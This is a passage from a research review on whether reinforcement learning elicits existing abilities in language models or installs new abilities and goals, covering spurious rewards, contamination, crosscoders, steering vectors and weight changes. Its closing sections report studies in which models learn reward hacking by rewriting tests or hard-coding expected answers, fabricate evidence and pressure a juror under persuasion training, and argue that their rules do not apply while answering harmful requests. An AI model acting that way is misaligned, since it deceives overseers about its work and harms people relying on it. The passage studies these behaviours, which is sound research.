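The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved by at least 13 points with every reward, but models from other families did not. OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points when rewarded for correct answers and nothing substantial from the other rewards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about seven points from informative rewards and got worse with spurious ones.

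A coin flip has no information about correctness, so the 21.4-point gain from coin-flip rewards must have come from the starting model and the training algorithm. Correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, but the 7.7-point difference is not a reliable measure of what they taught the model, because the runs did not all change the model in the same way. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in its answers to 325 of the 500 problems, although it could not run the code. After 150 steps, the number had risen to 430 when wrong answers were rewarded and fallen to 237 when correct answers were rewarded. The model trained with correct rewards had become better at solving problems in words, so those rewards may have taught it something that the coin-flip rewards did not.

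### Why a meaningless reward can help

The first part of Shao and colleagues' main explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had a better method, writing code, that it did not always use. It was right in 61% of its answers that used code and at most 35% of those that did not. Forcing responses to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its MATH500 score by 15 points without training. The same sentence lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19 points, because that model is more accurate when it reasons in words. Code does not explain the whole gain, since rewarding wrong answers still raised the MATH500 score when responses with code received no reward. Penalising repetition also raised the score.

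The second part explains how random rewards can favour the better method. Random advantages cancel out on average, so they should not push the model in any direction. But GRPO clips its updates, which in effect pulls a token's probability back when it has moved more than 20% from its old value. A token with probability 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but one with probability 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only pull that token's probability back up. Clipping therefore makes common behaviour more common, and in this model the common behaviour was also more accurate. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although a few runs improved by chance.

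Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes outputs more deterministic under spurious rewards, but find that this alone does not improve accuracy. They propose a model in which spurious rewards can help even on problems the starting model has not seen.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training, nearly as much as it rose with coin-flip rewards. Much of the gain from coin-flip rewards may therefore come from correcting for a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise this objection to this study and others.

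### Memorised problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization*, that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. It completed none of the LiveMathBench problems released after the model.

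They then generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorised. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it surpassed the best of 16 samples from the starting model. Random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewards for inaccurate answers made the model collapse. Results on the 2025 AIME, which postdates the models, also fit this explanation. Rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, although random rewards and rewards for wrong answers had each added about ten points on the 2024 AIME.

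Memorisation clearly explains part of the gain, but these tests do not show that it explains all of it. A placebo could work by changing the model's method and still fail on long arithmetic, where there may be no better method to switch to. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which simple recall would not allow. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the network, but it assumes that any question RL turns from wrong to right was leaked, which is what it would need to show. A cleaner test would use new competition problems that are as easy as those in MATH500 and suit the same methods.

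Contamination affects the sampling evidence as well as the placebo experiments, because much of that evidence also comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Recalling a memorised solution counts as elicitation, but it is little evidence of whether RL can teach a model to reason.

### One training problem

Shao and colleagues also repeated a method that trains on a single problem with its correct answer. That problem and answer are the only outside information in the run, since the answer determines every reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 26.0 points on MATH500, a large improvement over the untrained model but only 4.6 points more than it gained from coin-flip rewards.

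Qwen2.5-7B gained 13.2 points, reaching 54.8%. The method's developers released a checkpoint that scored 71.2% in the same evaluation, so the result depends heavily on training details. Most models from other families did not improve.

### What the bits do and do not measure

RL cannot have stored the answers in a tiny update. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a gain of 15 points means about 200 more correct answers. An update of 208 bits has about one bit for each of these answers, which is far too little to store them, so the frozen network must have computed them.

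It is harder to rule out that RL added a new procedure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information has to be added to the starting model, which comes close to a definition of elicitation. But their measure covers only the length of the addition, and a short addition can start a long computation, just as a few lines of code can compute a billion digits of π. The instruction "check every case before you answer" takes fewer than 300 bits as plain text and could add thousands of tokens of work to a response. If the starting model never did that work in any of its samples, RL installed the behaviour relative to that sampling budget, however small the update. A short update may also be hard to find, since 208 bits allow about 4 × 10⁶² different settings.

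The argument would also count nearly all RL with binary rewards as elicitation, because such rewards supply little information. Given the starting model, the prompts, the algorithm and the random seeds, the list of rewards determines the final weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for supervised training, where one person can send another a trained model by sending only the training labels. In the long flat phase of DELTA's training, the model earned the strict reward on less than 1% of attempts, so each attempt supplied at most 0.08 bits on average, and the roughly 346,000 attempts supplied less than 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. Even DELTA, one of the best candidates for installation, therefore needed very little information from the strict reward.

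Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that tracks learning more closely. For each training example, it subtracts the final model's average loss on new examples from the model's loss just before training on that example, then adds up the differences. Random labels score near zero because the model learns nothing from them that generalises. In their toy models, one example can settle a large uncertainty about which rule applies, so a small training set does not prove that the model had the rule before training. However, the measure needs correct labels, and RL provides only rewards.

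Another objection is that TinyLoRA's fixed parts depend on the starting weights, but that dependence is fair when the measure takes those weights as given. The random matrices contain no information about mathematics. Picking the best of seven learning rates adds less than three bits of information, and picking the best of a million random seeds would add only about 20. However, the 13 numbers change every adapted matrix in the network, so an update with a short description is not necessarily a small change.

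### A test on tasks that start at zero

These results all come from mathematics, mostly on problems that the starting models could sometimes solve. To find out whether a tiny update is a sign of elicitation, an experimenter could apply the same restrictions to a task with no initial success, such as DELTA's main puzzles:

1. Confirm with several hundred thousand samples that the starting model fails.
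2. Repeat the successful training recipe with 13, 200, 10,000 and several million trained numbers, and plot the final score against the size of the update.
3. Repeat it with random rewards as a placebo.
4. Train the same adapters to recall 1,000 invented pairs, each with 1,024 equally likely answers. This takes 10,000 bits, so an adapter with 13 numbers has to fail.

If the small adapters failed on the puzzles, they might be too small to hold the skill, or RL might be unable to learn it with so few trainable parameters. Fitting the same adapters to the outputs of a fully trained RL model would help distinguish these explanations.

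If training only 13 numbers were enough to solve the puzzles, the starting model must already have had nearly everything it needed, even though sampling never found a solution. The small amount of training information would then be evidence of elicitation, while the failure of sampling would be evidence of installation. If the puzzles needed thousands of times more trained numbers than GSM8K, even when the training only had to match a model that had already been through RL, that would suggest that RL had added a substantial new procedure to the weights.

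## Do new representations appear inside the model after RL?

A very small update can still change what a network computes, so some researchers look inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, called a feature, and that the activations are roughly a weighted sum of the few features present at that moment. To find these features, they train a separate small network to reconstruct the activations with only a few features active at a time. The resulting list of features is called a sparse dictionary.

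Experimenters can look for new representations by giving the starting model and the RL model the same text and comparing their features. RL may have created a feature that the starting model lacks, strengthened an existing one, or changed when the model uses an existing one. A new feature would suggest that RL installed something new, while the other two changes fit elicitation better.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

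Two separately learned dictionaries are hard to compare, because feature 12 in one need not correspond to feature 12 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe the standard design. For a starting model S and an RL model R, it works as follows:

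1. Feed the same text to both models and record their activations h_S and h_R at one layer.
2. Compute a single activation for each feature j from both models: fⱼ = max(0, eⱼˢ · h_S + eⱼᴿ · h_R + bⱼ).
3. Reconstruct each model's activations with its own decoder vectors: h_S ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼˢ and h_R ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼᴿ, plus a constant for each model.
4. Adjust all the vectors so that the reconstructions are accurate while few features are active.
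5. Compare the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors: ratio = ‖dⱼᴿ‖ / (‖dⱼˢ‖ + ‖dⱼᴿ‖).

A ratio near 0.5 means the two models share the feature. If the lengths are 0.1 for the starting model and 1.9 for the RL model, the ratio is 0.95, and the feature seems to belong almost entirely to the RL model. A ratio near 0 means RL has removed the feature.

### RL and supervised training from the same base

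Any training changes a network, so a count of new features after RL means little without a comparison. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three models on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and the other to imitate correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model.

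The two versions behaved differently outside mathematics. Supervised training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, from 77.6% to 30.1%, while RL left it at 76.1%. On MATH500, the two versions were close, at 69.2% and 71.4%.

In crosscoders on a middle layer, both the supervised and RL-trained versions shared most features with the base model. After supervised training, however, many features had a ratio above 0.8, with some close to 1, and others had a ratio close to 0. After RL, few features had a ratio near 0 or 1. Shi and colleagues present these results in histograms without percentages, so they don't give the share of features that RL created or kept. A crosscoder covering all three models at once produced the same contrast.

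The contrast may not come from RL. Supervised training used a learning rate 50 times higher, and larger steps can move a network further whatever the training signal. The supervised version also had to learn another model's style. A better baseline would be supervised training on the base model's own correct solutions, stopped when its KL divergence from the base model matched the RL version's.

Shi and colleagues also ranked the features most specific to each trained version at five points during training. With supervised training, the top 50 features stayed mostly the same, but with RL the list changed almost completely from one point to the next until late in the run. They take this as a sign that RL keeps reorganising the features. But if RL creates hardly any new features, small random differences would decide which ones reach the top 50, and the list would change even without any reorganising.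 They also trained a separate crosscoder for each point, although they warn elsewhere that features from separately trained crosscoders do not correspond.

### Switching features off and on

To find out which features matter, Shi and colleagues collected non-math questions that the RL version answered correctly and the base model did not. They selected the features that were more active in the RL version on these questions and kept those that appeared in all five question sets. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

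Setting these features to zero in the RL versions made the answers to 14% to 46% of the selected questions wrong, depending on the model and the set. Setting them to a high fixed value in the base models made 12.5% to 56% of the answers correct. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge and circuitry but did not activate them.

The choice of questions may make both effects look stronger than they are. The base model gets all of these questions wrong and the RL version gets them all right, so any disturbance can only raise the base model's score and lower the RL version's. Random guessing would get about 25% of four-option questions right. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions that played no part in choosing the features, the gains were 23% and 24%. On PIQA, which has two options per question, they were 28% and 33%, below the 50% expected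 from guessing. The 56% gain on SciQ, a set of science questions, is well above chance and harder to explain this way. Shi and colleagues don't report a control that changes the same number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much of each effect comes from disturbance alone.

### False exclusive features

The crosscoders in this study are trained with a penalty that keeps few features active. For each feature, the penalty is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors, fⱼ(‖dⱼˢ‖ + ‖dⱼᴿ‖). Minder and colleagues show two ways this penalty can make a feature shared by both models look exclusive to one.

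In the first case, a feature is present in both models but weaker in the starting model. Training shrinks the feature's decoder vector for the starting model to zero because this reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The feature then seems to exist only in the RL model.

In the second, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two exclusive ones. The penalty on a shared feature with activation a is a(‖dˢ‖ + ‖dᴿ‖). The total penalty on two exclusive features with the same activation is a‖dˢ‖ + a‖dᴿ‖, which is equal, so the penalty does not favor the correct description, a single shared feature.

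A different rule, BatchTopK, largely prevents both errors. It does not penalise the length of the decoder vectors, and it allows only a fixed number of active features per batch of text, so splitting a shared feature uses up two places instead of one. Minder and colleagues also developed Latent Scaling, which measures how strongly a supposedly exclusive feature appears in each model's activations. It finds the multiplier β that best fits the feature's RL decoder vector to each model's activations, then computes the ratio β_S/β_R. A ratio near 0 confirms that the feature is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it.

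The experiment tested three relevant pairs of models. The RL pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a model trained from it with ProRL, a long RL recipe. ProRL's effect on puzzles was among the better evidence that RL installs something new.

| Pair of models | Apparently exclusive, with the penalty | Of these, false | Apparently exclusive, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after ProRL | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
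| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK found features exclusive to the chat model, so finding none for ProRL is not simply a failure of the method. Medical training also produced no exclusive features, so this result is not unique to RL.

The zero also depends on the text used to search for new features. For the ProRL pair, Minder and colleagues used ordinary conversations and mathematics solutions. ProRL's clearest lead at large k was on boxnet, the puzzle about planning how to move boxes, and a feature that the model uses only for such plans would not have shown up in that text.

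The penalty tends to produce false exclusive features, so it is probably not the reason Shi and colleagues found so few exclusive features after RL. It may have inflated the number they found after supervised training.

### Features that crosscoders miss

Crosscoders can also miss real differences. A feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each of two models reduces the total by 1.2, so training favors it over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. Rare features are more likely to be missed because they have little effect on the average error.

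Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, measured this bias on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones.

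*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one model's activations from the other's and trains part of the dictionary, excluding the features the models share, to reconstruct the difference. The training text includes answers written by both models, which makes the new behaviour more likely to appear in the data.

Kassem and colleagues tested the newer crosscoder on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a specific quirk, such as a false belief or a habit of giving harmful advice. In each model, they found a feature that influenced the quirk, while older crosscoders succeeded on six models at most. When they compared a model with an identical copy, every ratio in the reserved part of the dictionary lay between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences. They did not test it on reasoning models trained with RL, where a rare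 but decisive new feature would be most interesting.

Even an accurate list of features can leave out much of the difference between two models. Minder and colleagues took the Gemma base model's activations, added all the differences their crosscoder had captured, and let the chat model's later layers finish the computation. Over whole responses, this cut the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions by 59%. Adding only the differences the crosscoder had missed cut it by slightly more.

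### Old features in new circuits

A crosscoder with a perfect dictionary could still miss a new ability, because it compares what two models represent at one layer, not how they compute it. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, RL taught a model to nest string functions that it had previously used only one at a time. RL may have added only a connection that passes one function's output to the next. If so, the crosscoder would classify every feature as shared, even though the trained model had learned a procedure that the starting model could not carry out within the sampling budget.

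An exclusive feature does not necessarily represent a new ability either. In the Gemma chat model, 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where a message begins or ends.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that the model now uses at different times, because it computes one activation for both models. In their penalty-based crosscoder for Gemma, they found 109 pairs of features, one exclusive to each model, whose decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts. The two models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

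Models with similar features may still behave differently, since a network can represent something without using it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network. To establish what a feature does, an experimenter has to change it and observe the effect on the output.

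Testing a crosscoder on models whose training history is known would show how much it can detect. An experimenter could use it to compare Qu's Gemma model before and after the RL that taught it to combine two string operations, and do the same for a model that learned one of the operations for the first time from written examples. If the crosscoder found nothing new in the second case, where training had clearly added an operation, then finding nothing new after RL would be only weak evidence that RL had added nothing.

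### Does RL teach a model when to reason?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, take a more constructive approach. They try to rebuild a reasoning model's performance from its base model and a few steering vectors:

1. Collect the reasoning model's solutions, average its activations over each sentence, and learn a dictionary of only 5 to 15 features. Each should correspond to a type of reasoning step, such as checking a result, backtracking or setting a subgoal.
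2. Run the base model over the same solutions and find the positions where the two models predict different next tokens. Label each position with the most active feature.
3. For each category, train a steering vector that makes the base model predict the reasoning model's token at those positions. A small network learns how strongly to apply the vector.
4. Let the base model write new solutions while the reasoning model reads along. Wherever their predictions differ, add the vector for the category that is most active in the reasoning model. The base model still chooses the token.

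The categories are fairly stable. When Venhoff and colleagues relearned one dictionary with five random seeds, 93% of the features matched on average.

The experiment tested four RL models from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) project, four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. Scores in the table are percentages. The average recovery rate covers MATH500, GSM8K and a third set of mathematics problems.

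| Reasoning model | MATH500: base / hybrid / reasoning model | Recovery, MATH500 | Average recovery | Tokens steered, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3 / 36.2 / 36.6 | 95% | 95% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 | 83% | 81% | 4.9% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6 | 50% | 62% | 5.9% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 60% | 68% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 / 68.1 / 93.4 | 6% | −2% | 12.0% |
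| R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 | 1% | −3% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63.4 / 69.5 / 97.0 | 18% | 19% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 15% | 20% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 | 14% | 20% | 22.7% |

The RL models' average recovery rate is 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for the distilled models, although their individual results average about 8%. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones.

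The 32-billion-parameter models provide the fairest comparison. ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B share a base model and improved on its MATH500 score by similar amounts, 35 and 37 points, but the vectors recovered 60% of ORZ-32B's gain and 15% of R1-Distill-32B's. The size of the gain therefore does not explain the difference. The method may still be worse at capturing what distillation changes, as Venhoff and colleagues concede.

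They also removed parts of the method for two of the RL models and found that the vectors, the categories and the timing all contributed. The full method recovered about 77% of the gain on MATH500 and GSM8K together. Recovery fell to between 20% and 28% with random categories and was negative with random vectors. When steering was applied at random positions, recovery was −8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 28% for the largest.

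### What the hybrid leaves open

These results don't establish that the base models already had the ability to perform each step, because a steering vector can add content of its own. One model that Kassem and colleagues examined had been fine-tuned on false documents to believe that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. Its base model rejected this claim but accepted it when the experimenters added the vector they had found in the fine-tuned model, so successful steering didn't show that the base model already held the belief. Venhoff and colleagues trained their vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so those vectors could also have carried something that RL had taught.

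They argue that a few vectors, applied to a small share of tokens, cannot convey the answers. In principle the vectors could, as could a few borrowed tokens, because thirty choices among 15 categories can carry up to 117 bits. But training did not encourage such a code, and fixed vectors that have to work on every problem are more likely to carry general ways of reasoning.

Deciding "when" also involves more than timing, because the reasoning model processes every token and selects both the moment and the type of step. To check a calculation at the right moment, it may have to detect that something is wrong, which is itself an ability. Zhang and colleagues' simple rules for inserting "Wait" failed, which suggests that good timing takes more than a few obvious cues.

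However, some models can time their reasoning steps without an external signal. Sinii and colleagues added their single vector at every token and still recovered most of the gain, so the frozen network itself must have determined when each step was useful.

Some of the recovered gain may also have come from correcting poor answer formats. On MATH500, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61%, while the 7-billion-parameter one scored 64%, which is hard to explain by a lack of mathematical ability. Testing the base models with better prompts would show how much of the gain is due to the vectors. Even with the vectors, the largest RL model's hybrid scored 14 points below that RL model on MATH500.

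### What changes in the weights

Researchers can compare a model's weights before and after RL without a learned dictionary of features. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints and found that 68.5% to 96% of the parameters were unchanged after RL, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model, 86% of the parameters were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL on its base model.

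Many of these parameters may have changed too little for the change to show in the stored weights. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a total change of less than 0.00006 can disappear in rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the apparent sparsity vanished when the learning rate was raised to make the changes larger. It also cites work in which storing the weights more precisely had the same effect.

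Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms, and found that the visible weight changes overlapped more than chance would predict. RL also tended to avoid the strongest directions in the weight matrices, while supervised training changed them more. This suggests that RL preserves much of the existing computation, but it could still build a new circuit in the weaker directions.

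A sparse change can also hold a lot of new information. Changing 20% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model means changing 1.4 billion numbers, while Morris and colleagues trained only 13. Mukherjee and colleagues showed that training only the parameters that had changed in an earlier run worked at least as well as training all of them. On MATH500, one model scored 72.2% when they trained only those parameters and 69.8% when they trained all of them. But they needed the finished run to know which parameters to train, and specifying an arbitrary fifth of 7 billion parameters takes about 5 billion bits.

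Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL's update to each weight matrix had, on average, over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so it was not confined to a few directions. But Morris and colleagues' tiny updates used at most two directions per matrix, so the update that ordinary RL makes is a poor guide to how small a working update can be.

Sparse updates also occur without RL. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct solutions, 91% of the parameters stayed the same. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Like perplexity, sparsity can therefore miss a single rare but decisive step when used to test whether RL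 installed something new.

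## Can the same tests show whether RL installs a goal?

The experiments so far test what a model can do. RL may also change what a model tends to do, and developers want to know whether it can give a model a new aim, such as getting a high score by any means. Researchers would need to change the tests to answer this, because a base model can imitate almost any aim. For example, given the start of a story about a swindler, it will write the swindler's lines. Under the definition that works for abilities, nearly every aim is already within the starting model's effective support, so RL would almost never count as installing one.

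When testing for a goal, how often a behaviour occurs matters more than whether the model can produce it. A model that fakes a test result in one task out of 1,000 and a model that does so in most tasks have the same ability but very different dispositions. Where the behaviour appears also matters. If a model pursues an aim that nobody has mentioned, in settings unlike its training, and even when its instructions forbid it, imitation of the prompt is a poor explanation.

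A goal is also more than a habit. A model that always edits the test file may have learned only that action. If its goal is a good grade, it should stop editing the file once it learns that the grader penalises edits.

| Test for an ability | Version for a goal |
|---|---|
| Sample the starting model many times | Measure how often it pursues the aim under neutral prompts in many settings |
| Score the RL model's outputs under the starting model | Score only the decisive choice, such as the line that changes a test |
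| Match the gain with a prompt | Find the weakest prompt that produces the behaviour, and instruct the RL model against it |
| Apply RL to tasks with no initial success | Reward an arbitrary aim that the starting model never pursues |
| Control what the model learned earlier | Add or remove examples of the aim before RL |
| Compare internal representations | Look for a representation of the aim that the starting model lacks |

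### The rate before RL

Most of the relevant experiments are on reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting the tests that check its program. If hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, the idealised formula predicts that hacks will make up the same share of the rewarded answers to each prompt after training as before. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured how far actual training departs from this prediction.

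In one experiment, researchers trained a very small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. Before RL, the wrong answer received an average of 12.8% of the probability the model gave to the two accepted answers. When each problem had its own wrong answer, RL cut this share to 2.5%. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% after RL, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times higher, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

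The difference comes from shared parameters. Training on a problem that accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the other problems, while training on one that rejects it has the opposite effect. To a first approximation, the net effect is to make the wrong answer more likely when the share of problems that accept it exceeds the model's current pass rate. If 40% of problems accept the wrong answer, training on the other problems makes it more likely when the pass rate is 30%, but less likely once the pass rate exceeds 40%. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

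If this carries over to large models, RL should favour goals that earn reward in many environments. For example, it should favour working out what the grader checks and supplying it, which works in nearly all of them, over editing one kind of test file, which works in only a few.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models with GRPO on short programming tasks and changed only the tests that determined the reward. One set of tests let some wrong programs pass, and the other was stricter. With the weaker tests, the rate of wrong programs that passed leveled off within the first steps and did not grow, even when training lasted twice as long. The models had already written such programs before RL. The programs passed mostly because the tests were weak, so the result is better evidence about inherited mistakes than about deliberate cheating.

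In other environments, hacking does take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 RL runs on programming problems with loopholes and recorded when hacking took over, defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. A higher hacking rate before RL did not always mean an earlier takeover. With the same starting model, the timing also depended on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. The starting rate can therefore show that a behaviour existed before RL, but it does not by itself predict how quickly RL will amplify it.

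### Adding and removing the first examples

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) controlled whether models had learned from examples of cheating before RL. The model receives one file with a Countdown problem and another with the test for the answer, and it can edit both. It earns the main reward if the test passes. The researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they can count every answer that passes the test without solving the problem.

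When researchers applied RL directly to eight instruction-tuned models, two learned to hack and the other six improved at the actual task. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) cheated. The models still almost never hacked at the start of RL, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout RL. This is strong evidence that, for this model, RL amplified a tendency learned from the cheating examples.

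The share of cheating examples in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the original mixture. It hacked about 80% of the time after training on a set of 2,000 examples that included 100 cheating ones, about half as many as in the original mixture but a larger share.

The examples also influenced how the model cheated. After fine-tuning and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by making the test accept any answer, which was also one of o4-mini's methods. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack through RL alone, instead changed the target number to one it could reach. It had been given no examples of that hack in the experiment. To call this installation, an experimenter would need to show that the model almost never changed the target before RL.

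Khalifa and colleagues also told a model to exploit the loophole during RL, then removed that instruction afterwards, and hacking nearly disappeared. The model had learned to cheat when told to, although someone reading only its training transcripts might have inferred a general aim to cheat. The prompt used during RL can therefore change which disposition the same reward produces.

### Behaviour in new settings

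Some hacking did carry over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave their models HumanEval problems and a few of the test cases. Among solutions that passed those visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models could no longer use the trick from training, and instead copied the expected answers into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards.

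A control run with the same problems but no loophole would strengthen this conclusion, because narrow training might make models write worse programs in general. The closest comparison is a run that penalised hacks. As the penalty increased, the HumanEval rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15%. That is still well above 3%, but a successful hack still earned a quarter of the full reward under the largest penalty.

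RL for persuasion also increased misconduct outside the training tasks. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each model had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model, and could use only a fixed list of evidence. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small reward for following the format.

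After 100 steps of GRPO, the smaller model raised a juror who started at 10% by an average of 86 points, up from 49 before training. The larger model's average went from 37 to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies, including misrepresenting evidence and pressuring the juror, increased by more than 25%. Fabrication also increased in two settings outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

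The models already fabricated evidence before RL, so RL mainly elicited this behaviour. Its spread to new settings is closer to what a goal would produce, but a habit of adding convincing details would spread too. Wei and colleagues also asked the models whether their fabricated claims were true. Later checkpoints were worse at recognising that the same claims were false, so some of the increase in fabrication may reflect confusion about the evidence rather than an aim to deceive.

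### RL against instructions and earlier training

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether RL can override rules that a model has learned. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution whose rules include avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems and penalized them for answering the same requests written in plain language. Without constitution training, the rate of harmful answers to new requests in mathematical form rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with constitution training reached 60% in that time and roughly caught up after 120 steps. Putting the constitution in the prompt did not bring the rate close to its original level.

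The behaviour therefore persisted despite contrary instructions, but the model had learned from the reward a narrow rule about when to answer, not a general aim to cause harm. For the original gpt-oss-20b, harmful answers hardly increased on plain requests.

The constitution still affected the models' reasoning. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". After the same RL, the original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. RL may have changed how the models applied their rules without removing the rules.

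The other experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. Khursheed and colleagues then tested the models on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. RL raised gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate on one such set, Impossible-LiveCodeBench, from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained models also learned to cheat in programming environments, but on text tasks unlike the training tasks, they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b after the same RL.

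This study also shows why these experiments need control arms. One constitution-trained model lied more on an honesty test after RL that rewarded cheating, but lying also increased after RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, so the rewards for cheating are not needed to explain the increase. Similarly, a preference for American companies, which the constitution training had taught, often weakened after further RL even when the reward did not oppose it. General drift in the model can change a disposition, so the control should use the same amount of RL on similar tasks without the reward in question.

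### Does the model follow the grader?

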